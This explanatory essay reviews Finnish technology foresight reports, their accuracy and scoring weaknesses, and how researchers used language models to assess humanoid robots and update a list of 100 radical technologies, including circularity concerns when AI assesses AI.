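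Linturi (2025) describes his own experience of developing software with AI in *Tekoälyn ja tietotyön tulevaisuus* ("The future of AI and knowledge work"), a speech to a Finnish software company. Between the beginning of June and 29 August 2025 he developed an application of about 10,000 lines, including tests. OpenAI's Codex wrote the code, and another OpenAI model acted as chief designer and inspected the code every week. Linturi had noticed that the models got confused by long programs, so he divided the work into parts small enough for a model to understand and test separately. He compared the models to a pack of eager juniors, and said the largest tasks they could manage were at the level of a talented but supervised junior employee. This was one enthusiast's project, and the technology has since advanced. By late 2026 leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled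 person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them.

The application does part of a development director's job by looking for ways to use an organisation's idle resources and writing a business analysis dozens of pages long. Linturi remarked that once anyone can produce a good investment memo in an hour, such memos are worth nothing and people willing to read them are scarce.

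The economist Hyytinen (2025), in *Mitä tekoäly ja sen kehitys merkitsevät taloudelle ja tutkimukselle?* ("What do AI and its development mean for the economy and research?"), gives a reason why expert work proved so open to automation. Language models and AI agents can use tacit knowledge, which used to protect experts from automation because nobody could write it down as rules. Software also spreads faster than machinery. A company can offer a new model to customers everywhere on the same day, but it has to build each robot and get permission to run driverless cars place by place.

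Driverless cars are in commercial use, but only in some cities. In his speech, Linturi said Tesla's practically standard cars were already working as robotaxis in Austin, Texas. A Tesla employee still rode along to supervise, while Tesla's competitor Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities. Humanoid robots were further behind. Many American companies were piloting them in industrial and logistics tasks, and Linturi expected between 100,000 and a few million humanoids worldwide by 2030. The range is wide because it is hard to predict when exponential growth will start.

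Linturi and Kuusi were wrong about whether autonomous vehicles or AI services would arrive first, but they correctly judged AI services to be more important. They gave AI services a higher sum of impact scores, 159 against 134, and the vehicles ranked higher overall only because of their maturity value. With a maturity grade of 5, AI services would have totalled 795. The vehicles have not failed, since the projections run to 2037.

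Employment changes more slowly than the technology. Vuori (2026) of Aalto University warned Parliament's Employment and Equality Committee of growing polarisation. Highly skilled workers would become more productive and better paid, while the low-skilled would face stagnating wages and fewer entry-level jobs. The loss of entry-level jobs would later leave employers short of talent. Linturi's comparison of AI with junior staff suggests that beginners in well-paid professions would also lose the tasks on which they used to learn, if AI does the work of a supervised junior programmer or lawyer. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health, Työterveyslaitos (2025), in *Teknologinen muutos* ("Technological change"), likewise treats deeper inequality as the main threat from AI at work, and more time for meaningful tasks as the main opportunity.

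Organisations also hold the change back. According to Linturi, many in Finland have bought Microsoft's assistant Copilot and imagine that they now use AI, but have not reorganised any work. AI makes mistakes, as bookkeepers do, and companies dealt with bookkeepers' mistakes by inventing double-entry bookkeeping and audits. He thinks they should similarly give AI a defined share of the work and have people check it.

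### Has automation become decentralised?

The use of AI has spread widely, much as the 2018 report projected. Linturi says that as an entrepreneur he no longer needs an advertising agency or lawyers, because it is easier to explain things to an AI. He also argues that small firms have a new chance against large ones. About four years earlier, he gave GPT-3 the names of ten favourite authors, and it recommended better books than Amazon, which had his ratings of a whole bookshelf. He concluded that a company's own data is no longer the key to good AI. One person's book recommendations are weak evidence for that, but the general point has held up, since general models now do many jobs that used to require a specially trained one.

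A few companies make the strongest models, and Linturi's application depends on three of them: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Open models are an alternative, but the best of them are some months behind. Vuori expects the gains from AI to concentrate in firms that already use it well, which would then dominate their markets, and in cities with universities and skilled workers. According to Työterveyslaitos, ordinary employers are also beginning to use data on their staff the way platform companies do.

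Robots seem to be heading in the same direction. In his 2025 speech, Linturi expected a large share of them to get their instructions and new skills from a service provider, such as a cooking, gardening or security company. Manufacturers could keep ownership of their products and sell only the use of them, as Tesla does with rides. He also described a mixed form in which customers own their cars, but a central system controls them and runs them as taxis when the owners don't need them. The owners earn some money from this, like the micro-entrepreneur of 2018.

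The 2018 report's challenger regime for passenger transport is autonomous transport as a service, which a fleet owned by one company fits. Such ownership conflicts with the regimes for automation and for work and income, where the report predicted decentralisation and self-sufficiency. In the 2021 report, the heading for automation of work no longer mentions decentralisation, only AI robotising work and services. On present evidence, automation happens in many places and many people can use it, but ownership of the models and fleets is centralised. Better open models or cheaper robots could still change that before 2037.

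By 2025 Linturi considered the division of power, and with it prosperity, probably the biggest challenge. Dictators have always needed people to run the factories, the administration and the army, and robots could remove that need. Linturi told the audience that they did not have to believe this would happen within 25 years. But he asked them to imagine hundreds of millions of robots in daily life, all with eyes, ears and a network connection, and to consider whom those robots would obey after the next update.

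## How accurate the reports were, and what changed when AI wrote the assessments

Three years after the first ranking, Linturi went back to its 100 technologies and graded how far each had come. His main evidence was more than a thousand technology news links, which 132 people had posted in the project's Facebook group. He also went through the hundred entries himself and found advances that the group had missed. Progress could mean a scientific breakthrough, a better algorithm, cheaper production or wider use, and the fastest movers got five plus signs. Linturi then gave an average for each quarter of the 2013 ranking:

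| Rank in 2013 | Average rate of progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

Eighteen of the 25 technologies ranked highest in 2013 had made significant progress, and the top 25 contained as many fast movers as the other 75 together. High-ranked technologies were therefore more likely to move fast, but many of them did not. Ten of the top 25 got five plus signs, including self-driving cars, DNA sequencing, 3D printing and solar energy. The top 25 averaged 3.64, for a total of 91 points. If the plus signs are the grades behind that average, those ten account for 50 points and the other 15 average only about 2.7.

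Linturi thinks breadth of use explains the result, partly because it attracts investment. A technology that is useful in many value-producing networks can also keep advancing in others if powerful interests block it in one. He concedes that the result is not entirely surprising, because the 2013 formula already included a technology's maturity and the funding for its development. When he removed the formula's points for Finnish skills and export channels, the gap between the top and bottom quarters grew slightly.

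Some technologies ranked outside the top 25 advanced quickly. Small four-rotor drones, gene-based medicines, organ regrowth and ultralight materials all got five plus signs. Linturi remarks that many of these fast movers could have a dramatic effect on a single network, which counts for little in the formula. The clearest miss is drones, which had reached the top 25 by 2018 and have since changed how armies fight in Ukraine.

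The check could cover only technologies on the 2013 list. In 2016, Linturi proposed more than a dozen new entries, including blockchain, the internet of things, "verbots" that converse and write, and a general heading for AI.

Fast progress over three years also did not reliably predict what came next. In 2016 Linturi thought augmented reality glasses were about to reach a very broad market. He gave vactrains four plus signs, citing a test track under construction in California. Ten years later, most people still carry a phone and don't use such glasses, and no vactrain carries paying passengers.

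### How much the check proves

Linturi graded a forecast he had co-written. His co-authors Kuusi and Ahlqvist sat on the steering group for the check, as did Hietanen, who had helped to score the technologies in 2013. The gap between the top and second quarters is 7 points over 25 technologies, so it would disappear if Linturi had graded seven technologies in the top quarter one grade too high. The gap between the top and bottom quarters is 22 points, nearly a full grade per technology, and generous grading is less likely to explain all of it.

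The news links could have tilted the grades in the same direction. Reporters write far more about self-driving cars than about gas sensors, so a group that collects news will find more progress in the cars. Three years is also a short time to test a 20-year forecast. A technology with working prototypes and plenty of money will usually keep advancing for three years, so a ranking by maturity alone might have been as accurate. Linturi graded technical and commercial progress, whereas the 2013 scores estimated effects on society, few of which had had time to appear.

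Vähämäki, who had proposed the method, drew a much stronger conclusion. In the foreword to the check, he called the model "one of the best, if not the best" in the world for anticipating technology. He pointed out that nobody had objected when he called the 2013 study unique, and took this as evidence that he was right. The preface to Linturi and Kuusi's 2018 report describes it as "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies".

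In 2017 the European Commission started a project to adapt the method for Europe, and two years later the project published its own list of 100 breakthroughs. Others evidently found the method useful, but that does not show that its forecasts were accurate. Testing Vähämäki's claim would require comparing the 2013 ranking with other forecasts from about the same time, such as those from TechCast, a project that asks experts how individual technologies will spread. Linturi and colleagues criticise TechCast for failing to account for how technologies affect one another, but its forecasts could still have been more accurate than the 2013 ranking.

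### Growth between 2013 and 2018

Linturi and colleagues published their estimates of how far each network's total value grew between the two rounds on a logarithmic scale:

growth = 10 × log10 (total value in 2018 ÷ total value in 2013)

On this scale, 3 is roughly a doubling and 10 is a tenfold increase. The total for automation of work grew about 3.8-fold (a score of 5.8), and the total for education grew about 1.3-fold (a score of 1.0).

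These figures describe the authors' expectations, so they don't show that workplaces changed three times as much as schools. A network's total can rise because technologies matured, the authors thought of new uses for them, or the scoring changed.

Linturi and colleagues treat the two rounds as comparable despite the new scoring. The order of the networks would be comparable if the redesign had inflated every total by about the same factor, but it probably did not. In 2018, the two highest impact scores depended on helping the challenger regime. In automation of work, that regime is AI-based robotics, which several entries near the top of the new list support. They also divided some old entries into several new ones. Replacing one 10-point entry with three 10-point entries adds 20 points to a network's total without any advance in the technology. The growth figures are therefore weak evidence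 of how fast anything was changing.

### The weaknesses the authors admit

Linturi and colleagues concede that their scoring is coarse and that they give each technology a single maturity value for all its uses. They also say they gave up on tracing how individual innovations influence each other, because nobody can foresee that in detail over 20 years.

Another weakness is that the scores depend on who assigns them. In 2016 Linturi wrote that the ratings relied too much on how well each evaluator understood and remembered what a technology could do. Two years later he and Kuusi still set all the final scores themselves, in order to apply a single standard. In its study of humanoid robots, the Committee for the Future (2025) says the scale rises so steeply that correcting individual scores is unlikely to change the overall picture.

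This holds better for impact scores than for maturity values. Halving one of the neural networks entry's scores of 20 would have lowered its total by 50 points, while lowering its maturity by one grade would have reduced it by 191. The 100 maturity values therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the 2,000 impact scores. A single yardstick also has a drawback, because two people who share a mistaken idea of what AI can do will repeat it in every network.

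### From rejecting AI to using it

For a long time, Linturi and his colleagues did not think a machine could take over the scoring. Linturi wrote in 2016 that better models of the value-producing networks could at best make the evaluator's work easier, and that fully automatic evaluation was impossible. In their 2022 paper, he and his colleagues rejected AI for this work because it was weak at understanding social needs. They had some reason for this, since Linturi had seen GPT-3 produce made-up facts in front of the committee a year earlier.

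The committee had been interested in using AI for as long as the method had existed, but the idea became practical only with large language models. The workload also needed to be reduced. Finding the news took time, but imagining what a technology might do in 20 different areas of life took many experts and several rounds of work. In 2024 the committee asked for proposals, and researchers at the University of Turku took on a pilot, with Linturi as supervising researcher. The committee hoped the pilot would also pass his expertise on to a research institution.

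EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight* explains that the method seemed well suited to AI because it works from text and follows strict rules at each step. Researchers can turn those rules into prompts, the instructions they give to a model. The pilot covered humanoid robots, walking machines with hands that can use tools made for people. It aimed to save labour without falling below the quality people had achieved in 2018.

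The work went as follows:

1. Two researchers collected facts about the robots by hand from news, company websites and technical documents. Linturi wrote a general description of what such a robot can do.
2. The team revised the 2018 descriptions of the 20 networks for use with AI, separating the goal of each network from the qualities people want, such as comfort and safety.
3. AI models compared the description of the robot with each network and listed possible effects. OpenAI's o1 did this twice. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it a third time, with instructions to look for anything overlooked, including harm.
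4. Claude gave the robots an impact score in each network, using the existing criteria.
5. The researchers chose themes for policy, had Claude develop them, and then checked and rewrote the results.

The team erased the conversation between runs so that one set of answers would not influence the next. It chose the models for their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. It kept AI out of the first step because the researchers wanted their own understanding of the robots and would have had to verify any facts that AI collected.

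### What the pilot found

Humanoid robots got a maturity value of 5, up from 3 in 2018. This comparison is more direct than the one between growth figures because the maturity scale had not changed. Seven years earlier, humanoids had been laboratory prototypes, and now companies were competing to build a production model. The researchers profiled eleven projects, including five American and four Chinese ones. Batteries typically lasted two to eight hours, and the robots could carry 5 to 20 kilograms. Hands were a particular problem because they account for about half of a humanoid's mechanical complexity.

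The AI analysis predicted significant change in all 20 networks over the next 5 to 20 years, beginning with fields such as manufacturing and logistics. The effects listed for manufacturing included mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, new social classes based on who owns robots, easier customisation, and robots making illegal goods. In the remote impact network, a robot could stand in for a person who is far away, which would help isolated regions but also let criminals act anonymously. A common theme was a growing divide between people who benefit from robots and those without access to them.

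The researchers concluded that AI had found a wider range of effects than experts had in earlier rounds, and in much less time. The Committee for the Future attributes this to the structure of the method. A model tends to give an ordinary answer to an open question, but when it has to connect a robot with existential meaning or power structures, it produces ideas that people might not think of.

The claim about range is plausible, because a language model can list dozens of effects in seconds. Judging whether those effects are likely is harder. In 2018, outside experts reviewed the results in workshops, but in the pilot only the research team, which had also written the prompts, reviewed them. The study puts comprehensive coverage ahead of the accuracy of each prediction, and a long list that includes both mass unemployment and local economic growth will be partly right almost whatever happens.

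The team found that the AI's early runs focused on benefits and direct consequences, so the researchers had to ask specifically about harm and risks to whole systems. Some of the AI's ideas were irrelevant, and the researchers deliberately left questionable ones in the report so that readers could judge its work. This is partly why the report by Björkroth and colleagues runs to 272 pages on one technology.

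The team missed at least one plain error in a review it called rigorous. In the chapter on the state of robotics, Poland sends cavalry against German tanks in the First World War. Poland became independent only as that war ended, and the story is a legend about the German invasion of 1939. The researchers collected the material for this chapter themselves, but they also used AI for translation, style and some of the drafting, so we can't tell whether a person or a model made the mistake.

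In his foreword, Vähämäki insisted that people had made the decisions and that AI had not written the report. He proposed using AI to update the whole list of 100 technologies in 2026.

### The 2026 report

The same five authors carried out that update in 2025–2026 and gave AI far more of the work. In their project history, Linturi and colleagues say they used it in most steps of the method, including the search for new technologies. During the pilot, AI services had gained a "deep research" mode, in which a model searches the web at length and writes a report with sources. So they gave AI the kind of fact-gathering they had deliberately left to people in the pilot.

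Björkroth and colleagues wanted to find out how far AI could support the full process under "explicit analytical constraints". Fixed descriptions of the 100 technologies guided the search for evidence, and fixed descriptions of the 20 networks guided the assessment of effects. Written criteria covered maturity and impact. The report includes all of these, so other researchers can repeat the work with a different model. It sorts the technologies into 12 groups, up from ten in the 2018 report, and gives the sources and a maturity assessment for each entry.

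The pilot also called for researchers in a larger project to remove false findings before the next step or before publication. With 100 technologies and 20 networks, they would have 2,000 pairs to check. At five minutes a pair, one person would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, just to read and judge the assessments. Opening the sources would take much longer. AI has made the assessments quick to produce, so most of the work is now likely to be in checking them.

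The report has a 90-page summary and more than 2,000 pages of appendices, designed mainly for AI systems to read. All the entries follow a standard layout, and a guide for models lists where to find each kind of information. Readers can download the material and connect it to a model of their choice. Linturi also made a chatbot from it, Radical Technology Inquirer-GPT, which anyone with a free ChatGPT account can question. A separate chatbot, AI-Risto, draws on more than 20 years of Linturi's own material, according to Avatars Intelligence's *Engage in a Conversation with AI-Risto*.

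The 2018 report expected AI to compete with certified reports as a source of information, and in 2026 the committee published a report that people are meant to consult through AI. A member of parliament interested in home care, for example, can ask about it instead of searching 2,000 pages. However, Björkroth and colleagues expect the quality of the answers to vary with the model, even when the data and instructions are identical, so two members could ask the same question and come away with different impressions of what the report contains. AI could also make errors when collecting the evidence, assessing the effects or summarising them for the reader. Someone who follows the source references can trace such errors.

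### When AI assesses AI

The list of radical technologies has included AI since the beginning, so under the new procedure AI models help judge the importance of AI. Companies and enthusiasts publish a great deal about what AI will do, and a model that learns from such text, or finds it in a web search, may overestimate AI by treating their expectations as evidence. It could also underestimate AI, because its training ends at a certain date and AI changes quickly. Human experts read the same publicity, but those who wrote about AI for the committee in 2022 underestimated it.

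The pilot was also circular in a more specific way, because Claude proposed some of the effects and then scored the robots' impact. A model that proposes an idea as plausible will probably also treat it as plausible when scoring. The models also suggested improvements to the team's prompts. The researchers welcomed this and regarded AI's ability to evaluate its own ideas as a key finding.

Human judgement adds to the circularity. According to EPTA, the prompts should produce results that are credible and acceptable to an analyst who knows the original material. This catches nonsense, but researchers who adjust a prompt until the answers look right will tend to get answers that match their own expectations. The descriptions of the networks and their challenger regimes also come from Linturi and Kuusi. If the AI's assessment matches the 2018 report's view that a certain regime is gaining ground,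 it doesn't independently confirm that view, because the AI started from the future the report described.

In the pilot, the team tried to limit bias by using models from two companies, comparing their answers with its own expert analysis, and keeping a record of the prompts. The record is the strongest of these safeguards because it lets outsiders see how a result came about. Using two models is a weaker safeguard because both were trained on much of the same text and are likely to share some mistakes.

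A better check would be for outside specialists to score a sample of the 2,000 pairs without seeing the AI's scores. This would show whether the AI's scores differ more from the specialists' on AI than on, for example, batteries or gene technology. Having a current model redo the 2018 assessments would be a poor substitute, because its training data covers much of what has happened since.
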